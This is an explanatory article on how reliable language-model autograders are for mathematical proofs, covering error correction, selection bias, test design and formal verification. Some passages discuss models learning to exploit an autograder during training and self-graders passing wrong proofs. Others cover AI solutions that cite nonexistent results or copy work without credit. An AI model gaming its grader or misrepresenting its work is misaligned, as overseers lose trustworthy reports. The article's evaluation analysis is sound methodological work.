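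Since different methods suit different cases, another option is to choose a method for each problem. *Mixture of Graders* trains a small model to make this choice using the problem and its reference solution, but not the candidate solution. On university-level competition problems, this approach beat the best fixed method for every open model tested and lowered the mean squared error by up to 27.8%. Mean squared error combines bias and scatter, so the result doesn't show which of the two improved.

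## Relying on an autograder to rank, select or certify

Which grading method works best also depends on what the grades are for. Someone might use them to rank models by pass rate, to pick the best of several solutions to one problem, or to decide whether one particular proof is correct. An error that hardly matters for one of these uses can ruin another:

| Use | Errors that do little harm | Errors that do the most harm |
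|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Random errors, or a bias shared by all the models | A bias that differs between models |
| Picking the best of several solutions | A bias shared by all the solutions | A high grade for a flawed solution |
| Certifying one proof | Rejecting a good proof that someone can check again | Accepting a flawed proof |

A grader can therefore do well in a test and still be the wrong choice for a particular job. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* describes a pipeline, called Momus, in which a model writes proofs, grades them and revises them until the grader finds no fault. Its grader is deliberately strict and has no reference solution. The paper tested this grader on IMO-GradingBench, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. It also tested a version that could read three of the pipeline's earlier attempts at the same problem, and ProofAutoGrader with reference solutions:

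| Grader | Right category | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofAutoGrader | 59.4% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Momus, with three earlier attempts | 49.8% | 26.9% | 8.8% |
| Momus | 28.1% | 17.2% | 26.1% |

The plain Momus grader chose the right category about as often as random guessing would, but the pipeline solved more problems with it than with the version that could read earlier attempts. A pipeline does another round of work after a false rejection, but a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof.

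### Correcting a pass rate

If someone only wants to know how often a model's proofs are correct, they can correct for the autograder's errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The autograder in the earlier pass/fail example accepted 90% of good proofs and 15.7% of flawed ones. Its sensitivity (1 minus the false rejection rate) is therefore 0.90, and its specificity (1 minus the false acceptance rate) is 0.843. The pass rate it reports mixes correct and mistaken acceptances:

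observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the autograder passes 38% of a model's proofs, the corrected rate is 0.223/0.743, or 30%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for results graded by language models, and points out that the raw rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. For this autograder, the raw rate goes from too high to too low at a true rate of 61%.

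The corrected rate is uncertain because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Let θ be the true rate, p the observed rate and n the number of proofs the autograder graded. Let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of flawed and good proofs in the human-graded sample, q₀ the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues give the standard error as

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

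Running the autograder on more proofs shrinks only the first term. With the 100 human-graded proofs from the example (70 flawed and 30 good), the 95% interval extends about 9 points either side of 30%, however large n is. Grading 100 of the new model's proofs by hand, without the autograder, would give an interval of the same width. So the correction saves work only if the same human grades are reused for several models.

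The formula also shows which human grades would shorten the interval most. When most proofs are flawed, uncertainty about the specificity matters more, because the factor (1 − θ)² is large. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten flawed proofs, then choosing the rest to make the interval as short as possible.

### Why the correction can fail on a new model

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when a new model has a different share of good proofs, as long as the autograder's verdict depends only on whether a proof is good. That condition may fail for a better model, because the flaws in its proofs may be harder to spot.

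Suppose the autograder still accepts 90% of good proofs but now accepts 60% of the new model's flawed ones. If 80% of the model's proofs are good, the observed rate is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 84%. Applying the old correction gives (0.84 + 0.843 − 1)/0.743, or 92%. The corrected rate is 12 points too high, compared with 4 points for the observed rate.

In general, if only the false acceptance rate changes, the error in the corrected rate is

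(1 − θ) × change in false acceptance rate / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, so a change in the false acceptance rate causes a larger error when the autograder is weak. Error rates seem to depend on who wrote the proof. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own solutions on ProofBench leniently.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a case where the correction makes the worse model look much better. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and two larger models graded them. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows the estimated difference, with positive figures meaning that Gemma was better:

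| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Human grades for each model, adjusted by the autograder | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With the shared correction, the 95% intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero, so a reader could not have detected the error from them. Separate corrections avoided this false confidence, but their intervals were about 100 points wide. The last method got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

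The graders were unusually poor here. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The rates above give ProofAutoGrader a J of 0.62 on IMO-GradingBench, so the same change in error rates would distort a corrected rate much less. But Fiedler found that the shared correction also distorted the comparison on mathematics questions, where J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and didn't clearly differ between the models. It put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind Qwen, although the two were almost equally accurate, and the intervals again excluded zero.

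The method in the last row of the table, called PPI++, needs human grades for a sample of each model's own solutions:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (autograder's pass rate on all solutions − autograder's pass rate in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, and is about 0.66 for the autograder in the example. Suppose humans pass 34 of 100 sampled proofs. The autograder passes 42 of the same 100, but only 38% of the model's proofs overall. The sampled proofs are probably a little better than the model's average, so the estimate moves down from 34% to 34 − 0.66 × (42 − 38), or about 31%.

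The interval then extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, as narrow as if humans had graded almost 200 proofs. If the autograder is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human grades. This method is safer than reusing a correction estimated on another model, but humans have to grade a new sample for every model.

### Designing the test

A test of an autograder can look more precise than it is if many of the solutions answer the same problem. The 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench cover only 30 problems. If an autograder misreads one marking scheme, it may misgrade most of the 33 or so solutions to that problem. If its errors on solutions to the same problem have a correlation of 0.1, then by the formula used earlier for panels, the 1,000 solutions give only about as much precision as 240 independent ones.

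Grayzel allowed for this by resampling whole problems. The method draws 30 problems at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the solutions to each one and recalculates the result. Doing this many times shows how much the result depends on which problems were in the test. After resampling, Grayzel still found that two of the inexpensive models and the panel were no worse than frontier models at pass/fail grading. Fiedler advises keeping two models' answers to the same problem paired during resampling, since a hard problem lowers both scores.

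A second risk is choosing a grader or a rule because it happened to do well on the test data. Grayzel chose the three panel members and the majority rule on one sample of 200 solutions, then tested them on another 200. Grayzel added the unanimous rule during the analysis and predicted that it would be the clear winner on the 600 solutions not yet used. It wasn't. It agreed with the human verdicts 87.3% of the time, while the combined rules ranged from 86.8% to 87.8%. It was still more precise than the majority vote, with a precision of 0.861 compared with 0.776.

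Grayzel sampled individual solutions, so the 600 unused ones presumably answer the same 30 problems. That check therefore covers new solutions but not new problems. Grayzel also repeated the comparison on ProofBench, which has new problems as well as new solutions, and the unanimous rule again had higher precision.

The autograder also has to stay the same. Grayzel reached the open models through a service that passes requests to a changing group of hosting companies, and a single model's agreement with humans varied by about 2 points between runs. Some of this variation is ordinary randomness, but Grayzel recommends using a single host and recording which one.

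Fiedler advises stating whether reported results are raw or corrected and where the human grades came from. A report should also include the autograder's sensitivity, specificity and J, and specify which sources of uncertainty the confidence intervals cover. A comparison of two models should include the difference in J between them. If these figures look bad, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

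Following this advice gets harder as models improve, because strong models produce few flawed proofs to test the autograder on. If 80% of a new model's proofs are good, a human-graded sample of 100 contains only about 20 flawed ones. A false acceptance rate of 60% measured on those 20 has a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 80%.

### Picking the best of 16 proofs

An autograder that picks the best of several proofs only has to rank them correctly, mainly at the top. Ma and colleagues tested this on new proofs outside ProofBench. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts graded all 464. An autograder then chose one proof per problem, and its score was the average human grade of the proofs it chose.

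| How the proof was chosen | Average human grade, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| o3 judging each proof correct or incorrect | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Highest human grade | 4.62 |

ProofGrader, the best autograder in Ma and colleagues' main experiment, takes the median of five gradings by o3, which is given a reference solution and a marking scheme. They report that it closed 78% of the gap between the correct/incorrect grader and the human choice, scoring 4.14 compared with 2.48 and 4.62 respectively.

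The ProofGrader paper attributes the weak result of the correct/incorrect grader to ties. If that grader passes five of the 16 proofs, it can't distinguish a barely acceptable one from an excellent one. But part of ProofGrader's advantage must come from its marking scheme, because an autograder that gave grades from 0 to 7 without any extra material also did much worse than those with a scheme.

The true gap between ProofGrader and the human choice may be smaller than the measured gap. Half of the proofs had only one expert grade, and picking the highest of 16 human grades favours proofs that an expert graded too generously. The 4.62 is the average of those same grades, so these errors inflate it. ProofGrader's choices don't benefit from them in the same way.

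Ma and colleagues also had o3 compare proofs two at a time, either in a tournament, where every proof was compared with every other, or in a knockout, where the winner of each pair went through to the next round. ProofGrader did better than both, and some of the comparison methods seemed to get worse as the number of proofs grew. For 16 proofs, the tournament takes 120 comparisons and the knockout takes 15, while ProofGrader takes 80 gradings. The paper describes the comparison methods as needing much more computation than ProofGrader, which is true of the tournament but not of the knockout.

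An average of 4.14 is also well below a pass. ProofGrader was good at finding the best available proof, but that proof was often wrong or incomplete, so a user could not assume that its choices were correct.

### Why high grades contain more mistakes

A proof can get a high grade because it is good or because the autograder overrated it, so picking the highest grade selects for both quality and overrating. Suppose the true quality of a model's attempts at one problem and the autograder's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the errors average zero and are unrelated to quality. The highest of 16 grades will then be about 2.5 points above the mean on average, and half of that will be error. The autograder therefore overrates the chosen attempt by about 1.25 points on average, and by about 1.8 points if there are 100 attempts.

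Selection still helps in this example, because the chosen proof is also better than average by the same amount. The danger is greater when the model cannot solve the problem. If an autograder accepts 5% of flawed proofs and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 flawed proofs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A pipeline that keeps generating proofs until one passes will therefore often return a flawed proof when the model can't solve the problem.

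Revising a proof to address the grader's comments can make this worse, because the revisions remove the flaws the grader detects and leave the others. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* is named after this process, in which repeated revision settles on a wrong solution that both the writer and the grader rate as more or less correct. In the Huang and Yang pipeline, the model's own grader gave a solution full marks five times in a row for 28 of the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench. Most of those solutions were completely wrong, and expert graders gave the pipeline a score of only 24%.

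A separate autograder may miss such failures. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* reports its own single run of Huang and Yang's pipeline, in which ProofAutoGrader identified only one wrong solution that the pipeline had accepted. The paper warns that ProofAutoGrader doesn't reveal all the cases that Luong and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that ProofAutoGrader uses the same model as the pipeline.

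Expert and automatic grades for the paper's own pipeline matched closely in runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper's best result, 87.6% on the advanced problems, comes from the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which only ProofAutoGrader's score is available. Relying on that figure means assuming that ProofAutoGrader is as accurate on the newer model's proofs as on the older models' proofs. It may be, but earlier comparisons with expert grades are least informative about a new model's errors.

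To avoid accepting wrong proofs, the pipeline tests doubtful claims separately from the proof. When a proof stalls, a model lists the unproved statements it depends on. Other copies of the model, which have not seen the proof, then try to prove or disprove each statement. If one of them disproves a statement, the original approach fails and the pipeline can drop it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing this step lowered the score from 55% to 34.3%, even though the shortened pipeline had a generous computing budget. In one case, the shortened pipeline's grader gave 6 out of 7 to a completely incorrect solution.

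### Training on an autograder's grades

Training a model on an autograder's grades also selects for high grades, because the model learns to do more of whatever earned points, whether or not the points were deserved. *QED-Nano* describes a small model trained this way on several thousand olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B graded the model's attempts. Higher grades from GPT-OSS-20B during training therefore don't show that the proofs improved.

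The project used a different autograder, Gemini 3 Pro, to measure the results. The table shows the scores before and after training on grades, both for a model that had already learned to imitate proofs by a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| ProofBench | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 57.5% | 67.5% |

The model gained 11.6 points on ProofBench, whose marking schemes follow the same method as the training schemes, but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, whose schemes are different. It may partly have learned to write what this style of scheme rewards. But it also improved by 10 points on short-answer problems, which involve no marking scheme, so it must have become better at solving problems too.

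A team member experienced in grading model-written proofs also read a sample of the proofs. They agreed with Gemini 3 Pro on most problems, found its grades slightly too generous at times, and disagreed strongly on one 2025 IMO problem, where the solution had an algebraic error and too many gaps. The team found no clear evidence that the model had learned to exploit the autograder. A check by one team member can't rule this out, and it covered the grades of Gemini 3 Pro, which did not grade the proofs during training.

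A stronger check is to have outside experts grade a fresh sample of proofs at several points during training, without knowing which stage each proof came from. If the autograder's grades keep rising while the experts' grades level off, the model is learning the autograder's mistakes. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* recommends treating a gap between autograder and expert scores as a possible warning sign.

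### How developers and mathematicians checked proofs in 2026

In 2026, laboratories used autograders to judge proofs by their newest models, usually with some human checking. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes one such procedure. Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six problems from the July 2026 IMO. A model drafted the marking schemes, which Anthropic checked against public reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then graded each solution independently, and a solution counted as correct only if all three accepted it.

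The panel accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts then graded one solution per problem and gave each 7 out of 7, for a total of 42, where a gold medal required 29. The claim of a perfect score is therefore based on human grades. Anthropic had decided in advance that the experts would grade the first solution to each problem, so it couldn't choose the most convincing ones.

The evidence that the other 18 solutions are correct is the panel's judgment, and the human check provides little evidence of how reliable that judgment is. If 39% of the solutions the panel accepted were flawed, six chosen at random would still all be correct about one time in 20. The panel accepted every solution, so the exercise provides no evidence that it would have rejected a flawed one. Two of its three members also came from the same developer as the model they were grading.

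Opus 5's ability is a better reason to trust the other solutions. Suppose 95% of a model's solutions are correct, and a panel has the error rates of Grayzel's unanimous rule, which accepted about 7% of flawed proofs and 78% of good ones. About one in 200 accepted solutions would then be flawed. Even if the panel accepted 60% of flawed proofs, one in 26 accepted solutions would be flawed. This reasoning doesn't apply to problems the model usually fails to solve, and open research problems are often among them.

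*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which human experts graded AI solutions to research problems. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published. The organisers ran four AI systems on the problems and had about 30 experts grade the 39 resulting solutions. Two or three specialists in the field reviewed each solution, which carried a random animal name to hide which system had written it. The organisers combined the reports into one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection.

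For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got "six or seven" basically right. Even after specialists had read every line, the count depended on what qualified as an acceptable proof, and some referees had asked the organisers to clarify the boundaries between the ratings.

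The referees' reports also suggest why autograders would struggle with such proofs. The solutions often covered routine parts in detail and passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes by calling it a standard argument. Some solutions cited papers that don't contain the claimed result. Three of the four systems were academic pipelines built around public models. These tried to check their citations, but many errors got through. To catch these flaws, a grader has to look up the cited papers and know which step is the hardest.

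Expert grading on this scale is hard to repeat often. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees per problem, then brought them together for a two-day meeting at Harvard. The project also paid its graders, Scientific American reports. Four months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Assigning two or three referees to each manuscript would require roughly 1,400 to 2,200 reports.

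OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Readers of the rest must rely on human or automated judgement of the written argument.

### What a formal proof settles

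Computer-checked proofs avoid the central weakness of autograders, which may accept a false step because it looks convincing. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the writer states the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. Polished writing and a familiar structure don't affect the check. If the program accepts the proof and nobody has added unproved assumptions, the formal statement is true.

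For example, such a check would reject the false inequality that ProofAutoGrader accepted in PB-Basic-002, because the program would require a proof of the inequality and none exists.

A person who knows the subject still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the program has no access to the intended meaning. PB-Basic-002 is about all positive real numbers x, y, z and t. If someone formalises it with whole numbers by mistake, the program will accept a proof that covers only whole numbers. If a typing error makes the conditions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Checking for such mistakes means reading the statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof, although definitions in research mathematics can be long.

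A formal proof also certifies the theorem, not the paper written about it. The paper can contain a sign error that the formal proof avoids, and anyone who learns the argument from the paper will learn the error. If the explanation matters, someone still has to check the paper against the formal proof.

Failure to produce a formal proof is much weaker evidence about whether an argument is correct than success is. The argument may be wrong, or it may be right but depend on results that nobody has yet formalised. In 2025, Ma and colleagues called automatic translation of ordinary proofs into formal ones brittle and extremely challenging. Translation has improved quickly since then, as the share of OpenAI's manuscripts with formal proofs shows, but more than half of the manuscripts still had none.

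Formal checking can't replace autograders for partial credit either. An incomplete proof fails whether it lacks one routine lemma or the entire idea, so a proof that deserves a 6 gets the same result as one that deserves a 0. This makes formal checking a poor way to choose which of 16 unfinished attempts to continue, the task where graded scores were most useful in the ProofBench test.

A proof assistant also doesn't check whether a result is new or properly credited. In First Proof, three systems solved the second problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result. Several solutions copied the earlier paper's terminology and even its labels without citing it. The referees noticed because they knew the field. A proof assistant would have accepted a correct formal version of the argument without indicating its source.
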